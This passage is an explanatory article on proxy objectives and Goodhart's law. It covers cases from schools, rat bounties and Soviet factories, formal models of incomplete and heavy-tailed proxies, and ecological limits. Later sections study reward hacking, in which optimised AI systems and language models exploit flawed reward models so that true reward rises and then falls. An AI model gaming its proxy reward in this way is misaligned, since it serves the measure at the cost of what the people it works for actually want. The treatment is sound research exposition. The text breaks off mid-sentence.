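# Optimising measurable proxies: how output, growth and engagement targets diverge from human values and Earth-system limits

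## What a proxy objective is and how it can be wrong

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of what they value. School boards care about education but track test scores. Governments care about how well their citizens live but track gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces in a year. Social media companies rank posts by the clicks and viewing time they attract. The true objective is whatever the person or society values, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The proxy and the true objective often rise together, which is why people adopt the proxy, but they can diverge. Pursuing the proxy can then cause widespread damage, because a target for output or growth usually leaves out the fish stocks, soils and atmosphere that production depends on.

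Test scores are a small-scale example of the problem. A parent who asks whether a school is good wants to know whether its pupils learn to reason, to write and to go on learning after they leave. A two-hour exam samples part of that. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate public programmes, wrote in a 1976 paper, republished in a journal as Campbell (2011), that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence. He worried about what happens when scores become the goal. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score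 on that test.

Optimisation is the search for higher values of some quantity, whether by a teacher trying out lessons or a computer adjusting a program. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how far the search goes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models this pressure using a regulator who cannot act on G(s), the true value of a state of the world s, and so relies on M(s), the state's score on the proxy. The regulator accepts only states in which M(s) is at least some threshold c, and the pressure grows as the regulator raises c. A school district that keeps only the top-scoring hundredth of its teachers applies far more pressure than one that dismisses only the very lowest scorers.

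Proxy failure occurs when further gains on the proxy lower the true objective. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth draws the typical case as two curves that both rise at first, until the true objective starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising, though he allows that the decline can also begin immediately. The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* by John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), who use it more loosely for any divergence between a proxy and its goal. Neth's narrower definition is more useful for deciding when to stop optimising a proxy, because a proxy that has diverged slightly from its goal can still be worth pursuing.

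### Why people use proxies at all

It is often impossible to drop the proxy and pursue the true objective directly. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats in the city because they feared bubonic plague. John and colleagues point out that the officials could not take a continuous census of rats, and that even with a perfect census they would not have known whom to reward. They could count dead rats, so they paid for those, and later switched to paying for tails when the heaps of corpses became a nuisance.

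Limited observation is one reason proxies are imperfect. Another is that no ministry can anticipate every way people might respond to them. Decisions also require ranking the options. A headteacher who can afford only one reading programme has to choose one over the others, and anyone who ranks many options consistently is in effect scoring them on a single scale, however many considerations go into the score.

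Better measurement may be possible but cost too much. A team of inspectors could spend a month in every school, for example, but paying them would use money that could employ many teachers. Neth compares the cost of finding and pursuing the true objective with the value that people lose by maximising the proxy instead. The proxy is the sensible choice as long as the loss is smaller than the cost. However, estimating the loss requires some knowledge of the true objective, which was too expensive to measure.

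### Goodhart's law

The problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that an established statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the papers in 1976, identifies his contribution on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. Campbell reached a similar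 conclusion about social statistics at about the same time. He argued that the more a society relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more people corrupt the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997).

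Goodhart and Strathern describe a measure that stops being informative. Proxy failure is the stronger claim that the outcome gets worse, and of the three, only Campbell's law includes something like it. A measure can become uninformative without the outcome getting worse. For example, if a teacher quietly raises every grade, the grade book is no longer a reliable record, but the pupils know as much as they did before.

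### Three kinds of proxy

How a proxy goes wrong depends on how it differs from the true objective. Neth distinguishes three kinds of difference, and cases that Campbell collected illustrate them.

Some proxies omit features that matter. Managers at a government employment office rated staff by the number of cases each handled. The count left out whether an interview helped the client, and staff responded with quick, ineffective interviews. Formal work on proxies is most developed for this kind. Optimising such a proxy hard tends to push the omitted features to their lowest possible level.

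Other proxies include the right features but weight them wrongly. Rating employment staff by the number of people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the easiest cases and neglect the people who most needed help. Suppose finding work for someone long unemployed is worth three easy placements, but the rating counts every placement as one. An adviser who gives up one hard placement to make two easy ones then raises their rating by one point while reducing the real value of their work by one.

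A proxy may also have no value in itself and only correlate with what people value. Soviet planners once found the total weight or number of a factory's products a useful summary of its productivity. A nail factory would make its largest nails when weight became the official target, and its smallest when the count did. Builders needed nails of many sizes, and weight and count had only ever been signs that they were getting them.

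How to fix a proxy depends on what is wrong with it. A proxy that omits a relevant feature needs another measurement, and one that weights features badly needs a different formula. When a proxy is merely correlated with the goal, the person relying on it has to find out why the correlation held. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, so his cases show that such distortions happen but not how often.

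### Four mechanisms

A proxy can track its goal closely for years and then stop tracking it when people optimise the proxy harder. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that these tend to appear in roughly that order as optimisation increases.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. An exam score (M) is part knowledge (G) and part luck, or M = G + noise, so selecting the top scorers favours lucky pupils as well as knowledgeable ones. If knowledge and luck follow bell curves of equal spread, pupils who score 20 points above the average are on average only 10 points above it in knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also mild, since in this example higher scorers still tend to know more, so selecting them gives a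 disappointing result but does no harm on average. Demski and Garrabrant note that a statistician who knows how much noise to expect can correct for this by adjusting extreme scores towards the average. These points lend some support to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, which argues that the regressional case is not really Goodhart's law.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by a route that does not lead to the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. A teacher who changes the marks in the register is doing much the same. Drilling pupils in general exam technique is a subtler case. Scores on two different tests are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. Drilling changes that shared cause, so one score is likely to become a poorer guide to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*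 (2022) gives a hypothetical case involving a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. Because informative answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Pupils who study for two hours a night may learn more than those who study for one, but that doesn't show what would happen at ten. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, people treat a curve as a straight line because the bend was too slight to notice in their data, and optimisation takes them to where the bend dominates. In the other, their formula is correct for the range they observed, but a different relationship holds outside it. For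 example, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest layer of air. Demski and Garrabrant find extremal Goodhart especially worrying because there may be no sign of it under weak optimisation.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. Hanoi's officials soon saw live rats without tails, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged. The mechanisms often occur together. The Texarkana case was causal because the contractors raised scores in a way that bypassed learning, and adversarial because they did so for money. Proxies can also fail without bad faith. John and colleagues argue that blind selection among enough variants will eventually arrive at whatever raises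 the proxy most easily, regardless of its effect on the goal.

### Externalities and disagreements about values

Proxy failure occurs only when optimising the proxy leaves the optimiser worse off by their own standards. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) illustrates this with two versions of an invented case. In both, Mark builds a system that recommends posts to maximise engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks and time spent, and political polarisation rises. In the first version, Mark is dismayed because he cared about polarisation but left it out of the objective. If the harm matters more to him than the benefits of the engagement, this is proxy failure. In the second version, he learns that polarisation has risen and changes nothing. The system is doing what he wants, and other people bear the harm. Economists call this an externality, meaning an effect on people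 who have not agreed to it and whom the beneficiary does not compensate.

The software and the harm are the same in both versions of the story, so an engineer could not tell them apart by inspecting the code, but the remedies differ. The dismayed Mark needs a better objective, which he will welcome, while the unmoved Mark needs a reason to behave differently, such as a law or a price on the damage. Whether a harm counts as proxy failure also depends on whose objective is being considered. Profit can serve a factory's owner perfectly well and still be a poor proxy for general prosperity. The factory's smoke may therefore be an externality for the owner and a proxy failure for a government that relies on profit-seeking to make its citizens better off.

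People also disagree over targets because they want different things. One family wants a school that gets children into medical school and another wants a good orchestra, and measuring both perfectly would not settle the disagreement. There may not even be a common objective against which to judge the proxy. Korinek and Balwit recall Condorcet's 1785 observation that majority votes can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, under a few mild-looking conditions, only a dictatorship reliably turns individual rankings into a consistent social one. People can still agree on some things. Nearly everyone wants to save lives, for example, even if they cannot agree on how to rank many other things. The claim that a proxy has failed society is strongest where such agreement exists.

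### Ecological limits and values

A value ranks outcomes, whereas an ecological limit is a fact about how a natural system responds to what people do to it. If a fleet takes more fish each year than the stock replaces, the stock shrinks, even if everyone wants a bigger catch. Some limits involve thresholds, where a small additional pressure causes a large change. Ice warming towards its melting point, for example, stays solid until a final small rise in temperature melts it.

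Neth uses a model that separates what people value from what is feasible. A utility function scores every state of the world, while a cost function and a lowest possible level for each feature determine which states are feasible. If people come to care more or less about forests, the utility function changes but the feasible set does not. Ecological limits fit this model imperfectly. Nobody can reach an infeasible state in the model, but a society can exceed an ecological limit for years by depleting what nature built up earlier. For example, a fishery's annual catch may be at its highest while the fish stock is collapsing.

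A planetary boundary is a precautionary limit on human pressure on one Earth-system process. Setting it requires measurement, but also a value judgement about how close to an uncertain threshold people are willing to go, and at whose risk. That judgement does not change where the threshold is, if there is one.

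## Why maximising an incomplete objective sacrifices what it omits

An employment office that counts interviews gets quick, ineffective ones, because the count leaves out whether an interview helped anyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, used a mathematical model to work out when maximising such an incomplete proxy does harm. They had in mind a designer giving an AI system its objective, but the optimiser in the model need not be a machine. Neth applies the model to people who care about education but measure test scores.

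### The model

In this model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function gives the resources each state requires, and a state is feasible only if those resources stay within a fixed limit. Raising one feature while the rest stay the same always takes more resources, so once the limit is reached, one feature can rise only if another falls.

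In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the true objective increases with every feature, while the proxy increases with only some features and doesn't depend on the rest. An optimiser starts in a feasible state and moves through others, bringing the proxy towards the highest value the budget allows. They assume nothing about the route it takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that ranks posts. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The best feasible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, they end up with about 7.07 of each and none of the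 other two, for a total of about 14.1. In a simulation that started with plenty of diversity and well-being, the true total rose for a while, levelled off and then fell below its starting value. Optimising any other pair of features also left the total lower in the end.

### How omitted features reach their minimum

One of Neth's examples, a university department that maximises the number of papers it publishes, can illustrate the proof. The count omits originality. Suppose the department has reached the highest count its working hours allow, while its papers are still more original than the bare minimum. Originality takes time, so the department could make the papers slightly less original without lowering the count, then use the hours saved to write more papers. The count would rise, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as high as possible. Originality must therefore be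 at its minimum when the department reaches the highest possible count.

The general proof uses the same swap. Lowering an omitted feature slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and reduces the cost, because cost rises with every feature. Since the cost function has no sudden jumps, the optimiser can then slightly increase some feature that the proxy includes without exceeding the original cost, which raises the proxy. This swap is available in any state where an omitted feature is above its lower bound, so no such state can maximise the proxy. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted feature in that state is at its lower bound.

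The proof does not use the true objective, so, as Neth points out, it also covers proxies with no value in themselves. Suppose a ministry cares only about x but tracks y, because the two have usually moved together. Then x is the omitted feature, and maximising y drives x to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an omitted feature to its minimum is not always a loss. In one of Neth's examples, the true objective is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y may be at most 5. If neither feature can go below zero, maximising the proxy leads to x = 0 and y = 5. That state is worth 10, the highest possible value, because y is worth twice as much as x and counts equally towards the limit. Showing that an incomplete proxy does harm therefore requires a further condition on what people value.

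### A worked example

Neth's main example also has two features, which he suggests thinking of as happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true objective is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below zero, and a state is feasible if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Increasing a feature by one doubles the resources it uses, so a large amount of one feature takes up a lot of resources. The best state splits the 20 available units of resources evenly between the two features. Then 2^x and 2^y are both 10, x and y are each about 3.32, and the true objective, x + y, is about 6.64. An optimiser that maximises only x reduces y to zero. This still uses 1 unit, because 2^0 = 1, and the remaining 19 units allow an x of about 4.25. The true objective therefore falls to about 4.25.

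| State | x | y | Cost | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Budget runs out, from the better start | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| Poorer start | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Budget runs out, from the poorer start | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |
| True objective at its maximum | 3.32 | 3.32 | 20 | 6.64 |

Suppose the optimiser does not change y until it has used up the budget. Starting from (3, 3), the true objective first rises from 6 to 6.58. After that, increasing x reduces y at a growing rate. The last increase in x, from 4 to 4.25, reduces y by two units. The true objective ends at 4.25, below its starting value of 6.

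Starting at (2, 2) gives a different result. The true objective climbs from 4 to 6, then falls to 4.25 as the optimiser gives up y. The last stretch is proxy failure, because gains in x lower the true objective, but the final state is still slightly better than the start. Pursuing the same proxy to the same end point therefore leaves a society worse off if it began at (3, 3) and better off if it began at (2, 2).

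### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem relies on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. The condition concerns the set of states that meet the cost limit and reach at least a chosen level of the true objective, ignoring the lower bounds. For every choice of level, however low, this set must be closed and bounded, meaning that it includes its edges and does not extend forever in any direction. Someone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually exceed the cost limit or fall below the chosen level.

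Diminishing returns are a typical reason for Compactness to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in the true objective per unit of cost when that feature rises slightly. They show that Compactness holds if every feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature grows and some technical requirements are met. In the example with the limit x + y ≤ 5, sensitivity never shrinks, so it is always worth trading x for y and Compactness fails.

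The theorem states that Compactness is equivalent to the following guarantee. For any incomplete proxy, any feature it omits and any level of the true objective, however bad, maximising the proxy eventually takes the true objective to that level or below if the feature's lower bound is low enough. In Neth's two-feature example, a lower bound of −10 for y would let the optimiser reach a state worth about −5.7, and an even lower bound would allow a worse state.

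In their introduction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that a fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off from any starting state. They proved a weaker result, which requires the lower bound to be low enough. Real features may have lower bounds that stop the decline early, which is the first of Neth's two objections. His example satisfies Compactness, yet a society that starts at (2, 2) gains from maximising the proxy, because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −1, the final state would be worth about 3.3 and the same society would lose. A society might also impose such a bound deliberately, as a rule.

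Neth also objects that Compactness excludes reasonable objectives, namely those with a limit to how bad things can get. He rescales the true objective in his example with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every total to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and maximising the proxy still leads to the same corner. But every state now scores above zero, so requiring a score of at least zero excludes nothing. The states that meet the cost limit then extend without bound towards lower values of x and y, so Compactness fails. Neth adds that objectives without such limits cause other problems in decisions under uncertainty.

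The second objection is more damaging for practical use, because whether a proxy is dangerous should not depend on a rescaling that leaves every choice the same.

### Two conditions based on balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions that refer directly to the omitted features. *Minimal Balance* holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state that maximises the true objective. We know from the swap argument that a proxy optimum leaves all omitted features at their minimum, so if Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy never achieves the best feasible result.

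To make the condition plausible, Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget. Optimising the proxy is like letting some of them make a deal without the others. Minimal Balance requires only that the best deal for everyone gives something to at least one of those left out. This can fail if increasing the omitted features uses a lot of the budget or adds little value. In the example with the limit x + y ≤ 5, the best state contains no x.

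A society can miss the best result and still improve. But if a condition called *Actual Balance* holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The condition holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. In the worked example, the best feasible state with no y is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

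Applying the sigmoid does not affect either condition, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than the present one. Neither condition requires a numerical scale of value.

The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming its own conclusion. The swap argument shows that the omitted features go to their minimum. The only remaining question is whether this would be worse than the present, and the condition stipulates that it would. The condition is useful in practice because it identifies what a critic of a particular proxy has to show. For example, someone who objects to maximising farm output would have to name something the output figures omit, such as clean rivers, and argue that no feasible harvest could make up for losing it entirely.

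### How much a proxy costs

Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. In the worked example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. It is 1.75 when the starting state is (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, when the starting state is (2, 2).

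Replacing the proxy is worthwhile if the value lost in finding and pursuing the true objective is less than the ideal proxy loss, which is 2.4 units in this example. A society can use the actual proxy loss to judge whether maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing. Both calculations need a scale on which differences in value are meaningful, and Neth assumes for simplicity that only one state maximises the proxy.

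Both measures also apply to a proxy pursued to the very end. From (3, 3), an optimiser that stopped when the budget ran out would reach 6.58, only about 0.06 below the best state. Most of the loss in the example comes from continuing past that point.

### Including every feature

Adding the missing feature to the proxy does not guarantee a good outcome, because the proxy may still trade features off at the wrong rate. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that have this flaw but rise with every feature people care about. Such a proxy always leads to an efficient state, in which no feature can rise unless another falls, but an efficient state can still be bad. Cross and colleagues proved that when the set of feasible states is bounded, for every efficient state, including the worst, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In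 their example, a restaurant's automated manager has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

How wrong a proxy's trade-off must be before it sacrifices a feature depends on the case. In Neth's example, the proxy 20x + y includes both features but still leads to the corner where y is zero, as does any proxy that weights x at least 19 times as heavily as y. A rough weight on y can still be far better than none in this example. The proxy 2x + y leads to a state near (3.74, 2.74), worth about 6.47, which is only 0.17 below the best, compared with a loss of 2.4 when the proxy leaves y out. Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, not how likely anyone is to end up with one.

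### The long run

The swap argument describes where an optimiser ends up but not how long it takes to get there, a limitation Neth acknowledges. In the worked example, an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) and leaves y alone for as long as it can will have made four-fifths of its possible gain in x before the true objective drops below its starting value. The model does not show whether that would take a month or a century, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell deliberately avoid assumptions about the optimiser's route and speed.

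Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. They model an agent that is rewarded for raising a proxy but penalised for departing from a default way of acting, so a heavier penalty means less optimisation pressure. They prove that even when a designer can convey very little about the true objective, some proxy and level of pressure will make the agent do better than the default, as long as some of the default options are better than others. With no penalty, and under further assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than the default unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information. Their model differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, but in both a flawed proxy can help under light pressure and do harm under heavy pressure.

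Real optimisers may also never come close to fully optimising the proxy. A government controls only some of the features that matter, and Neth allows that this limited control might prevent proxy failure, though he thinks relying on it is unwise. People can also revise the proxy along the way, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

### When an omitted feature makes output cheaper

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper and published its reviews. One reviewer complained that the results relied heavily on the assumptions of strict increase and that the paper did not explain the intuition behind them. The reviewer restated the result about omitted features as the claim that if moving in some direction always makes more of the proxy available, an optimiser will move as far as it can in that direction. The reviewer thought the theorems reduced to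 simple intuitions like this one, and was unsure whether that was a strength or a weakness of the paper. Another reviewer rejected the set-up, partly because it assumes an agent that can perform arbitrary tasks, and doubted that a single number could capture human preferences.

For environmental questions, the most important assumption is that increasing any feature takes more resources, so reducing an omitted feature always frees resources for the proxy. This holds for a forest whose only effect on farming is to occupy land that could grow wheat. It fails if the forest also shelters the fields and holds back floods, because felling it then makes wheat harder to grow.

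In an invented example, a farmer has 10 hectares and leaves h of them as wild strips. With no strips, each cultivated hectare yields 1 tonne. Each hectare of strip supports bees that add half a tonne to the yield of every cultivated hectare, so the total harvest is (10 − h) × (1 + h/2) tonnes. The harvest is 10 tonnes with no strips and peaks at 18 tonnes with 4 hectares of them. A farmer who cares only about tonnage therefore keeps 4 hectares wild, even though the proxy does not count wild land.

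The swap argument still holds above 4 hectares of strips. A farmer who began with 8 hectares would plough up half of them, since each hectare ploughed adds to the harvest. Below 4 hectares, ploughing up more reduces the harvest, so the argument no longer holds. Now suppose that people also value each hectare of strip as much as 2 tonnes of crops. The best choice is then 6 hectares, with 16 tonnes of crops and strips worth another 12, for a total of 28. The farmer's choice of 4 hectares is worth 26. Maximising the harvest still sacrifices some of what it omits, but it lowers the total by 2, whereas removing every strip would lower it by 18.

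An ecosystem's omission from the objective is therefore not enough to predict that it will fall to its minimum. Neth's two conditions do not solve this problem, because both rely on the swap argument to show that omitted features reach their minimum. How far an ecosystem declines depends on how much it contributes to the proxy. A rare flower that takes up land and does nothing for the harvest is still as exposed as the original model implies.

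The contribution also has to reach the person who makes the decision. If the bees mostly visit a neighbour's fields, the strips take up land but add little to the farmer's own harvest, so the farmer has a reason to plough them all. The same is true if ploughing them would reduce the harvest only after the farmer's lease ends.

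## When a well-correlated measure stops helping

Harvest tonnage leaves out the value of wild land, but other proxies have no obvious omission. They track the true objective with some error, and a high correlation with it makes them look safe to maximise. Their safety depends less on that correlation than on how likely very large errors are.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models this with the equation M = G + ξ, where M is an option's score on the proxy, G is its true value and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. The options could be pupils, research proposals or computer programs. In most of the paper's results, ξ is independent of G, so good and bad options are equally prone to error. As before, optimising means keeping only the highest-scoring options.

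### Ordinary errors and rare large ones

Suppose that G and ξ both follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected value of an option that scores m is then, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves,

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances the fraction is one half, as in the earlier example of exam luck, so selection disappoints but still helps.

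Rare large errors have a different effect. In an invented example, 10,000 pupils sit two exams, and their knowledge follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Scores on the first exam combine knowledge with luck, which follows a bell curve with the same spread. The second exam involves no luck, but a clerk's typing errors add 100 points to the scores of ten random pupils. The table shows how much the admitted pupils know, in points above the average pupil.

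| Pupils admitted | Exam with ordinary luck | Exam with ten typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 12 | 17 |
| Top 100 | 19 | 24 |
| Top 10 | 24 | 0 |

A college that admits 100 pupils does better with the second exam, but one that admits ten gets only the pupils with typing errors, who know no more than average. Yet scores on the second exam have a correlation of 0.95 with knowledge, against 0.71 for the first. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model the correlation is 1/√(1 + Var(ξ)/Var(G)), where G is knowledge and ξ is the error in the score, and ten errors among 10,000 pupils add very little variance.

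### Heavy-tailed errors

The typing errors in the example are all the same size. A heavy-tailed distribution produces errors of many sizes, and the extreme ones become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Power laws are a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. If power-law errors of at least 10 points average 15, then errors of at least 100 points average 150.

This property can turn the correlation negative among the top scorers. Suppose a college admits anyone who scores at least 110. A pupil with 90 points of knowledge needs an error of at least 20 to get in. Errors that large average 30, so admitted pupils with this much knowledge score about 120 on average. A pupil with 10 points of knowledge needs an error of at least 100. Those errors average 150, so admitted pupils at this level score about 160. Among those admitted, a higher score therefore indicates less knowledge.

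El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this happens when G has a fixed range and ξ follows a power law. As selection tightens, the expected value of G rises, then falls, and ends up no better than a random choice. For such cases, they derive a rough lower limit of √(1/ρ² − 1) on the fraction of options to keep, where ρ is the correlation across all options. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least the top 49%, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

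The limit does not apply to errors that follow a bell curve, and it can be too cautious even when large errors occur. Under this limit, the college with the typing errors would admit about 3,200 pupils, although admitting 100 gave a much better intake. If a few research proposals are worth far more than the rest, and the errors have a thinner tail than G, the measure becomes more reliable at the highest scores.

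Errors in the measure M that depend on the goal G can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of G, but have heavier tails where G is worse. In that case, the expected value of G falls without limit as selection on M gets stronger.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the program has shown. The test used to score the program gave the user's original taste the weight of 50 past items, when it really had the weight of only five. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the test score and the user's actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The version with the highest test score produced a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that satisfied the user most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive and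 not compelling evidence, since they chose its assumptions.

### Weak, benign and strong outcomes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an outcome weak if the correlation between the measure M and the goal G among the top scorers falls to about zero, and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, instead classify outcomes by what happens to G itself. In a benign outcome, the correlation fades but G still rises towards its maximum. In a weak outcome, G stays below some level short of its maximum, and in a strong outcome it falls to its minimum. The same case can therefore have different labels under the two definitions.

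| Goal and error | Expected goal under hard selection | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bell curves | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Goal with a fixed range, exponential error | Rises to a plateau | Weak | Weak |
| Goal with a fixed range, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, with larger errors where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong |

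Only the last two rows show proxy failure. The last row comes from Majka and El-Mhamdi, who dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In their example, errors with a lighter tail made the goal fall faster, so tail weight alone does not determine the damage.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

A proxy can also fail without rare, extreme errors, because it points in a slightly wrong direction. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study programs that use numerical rewards to learn which actions to take. They describe each policy, a program's rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies make the policy a point in a many-dimensional space, and the achievable points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction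 in this space, so the difference between the proxy and the true reward is an angle. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

A walk across a field illustrates the argument. The walker wants to get as far north-east as possible but steers due east, 45 degrees off. At first, every step east is also progress towards the north-east. Then the walker reaches a fence and follows it in whichever direction leads further east. If the fence forces a turn of 60 degrees to the south, every 10 metres along it takes the walker 5 metres east but 8.7 metres south, which is a net loss of progress towards the north-east. With a 30-degree turn, the walker would go 8.7 metres east and 5 metres south, which is still progress. The walker loses ground when the original angle and the turn add up to more than 90 degrees.

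The fences correspond to the faces of the solid, which limit what any policy can do. Karwowski and colleagues prove that an optimiser taking the steepest route gains less and less proxy reward per unit of distance. Later faces therefore turn it further from its original direction, and the risk of losing true reward grows with optimisation pressure. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward lowers the risk.

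They simulated small worlds, including grids, cliff edges, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states, to see how often true reward falls. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended each pair to make ten proxies at increasing angles from the true reward, and optimised each proxy under a range of pressures. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on the worlds and angles they chose, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

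### Stopping early

The geometry also provides a stopping rule for anyone who knows that the angle is at most θ. The optimiser should stop once its proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the rate it achieved before it met any face. For the walker, θ is 45 degrees and sin θ is about 0.71, so the walker should stop when 10 metres of walking gains less than 7.1 metres to the east. The walker would therefore stop at the fence that forces a 60-degree turn but follow the one that forces a 30-degree turn.

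The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. The median loss was only about 0.1% in the random networks but over 40% in the cliff worlds. The rule loses reward because it stops optimisation when any possible true reward within θ of the proxy would start to fall, even though most of the others would go on rising.

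Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI systems, nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation of a proxy will stop helping. Developers cannot write what they want as a formula, so they cannot work out how the proxy's errors are distributed, especially in the tail. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, and suggest stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent.

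The two papers differ over what people can know about an objective they cannot define. Karwowski and colleagues need an upper limit on the angle, but not a formula for the true reward. They suggest estimating this limit from expert judgements or the amount of data behind a learned proxy, and acknowledge that if the estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection. Maier and colleagues assume that no such limit is available for anything as complex as human preferences.

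That assumption seems too strong where experts can judge outcomes case by case. But a sample of ordinary cases reveals little about rare errors. In the exam example, someone who checked 100 random papers would have about a 90% chance of missing all ten typing errors. The remedy Maier and colleagues propose has the same problem, because a developer with no idea where the turning point is cannot tell whether a given limit comes before it.

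### Over-optimised reward models

Language-model developers found early on that optimising a proxy can stop helping after a point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, on models of the GPT-3 generation, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and these labels were used to train other reward models, most of them much smaller. As the language models were optimised further against these proxies, their gold scores rose and then fell.

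The simplest method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed the curve

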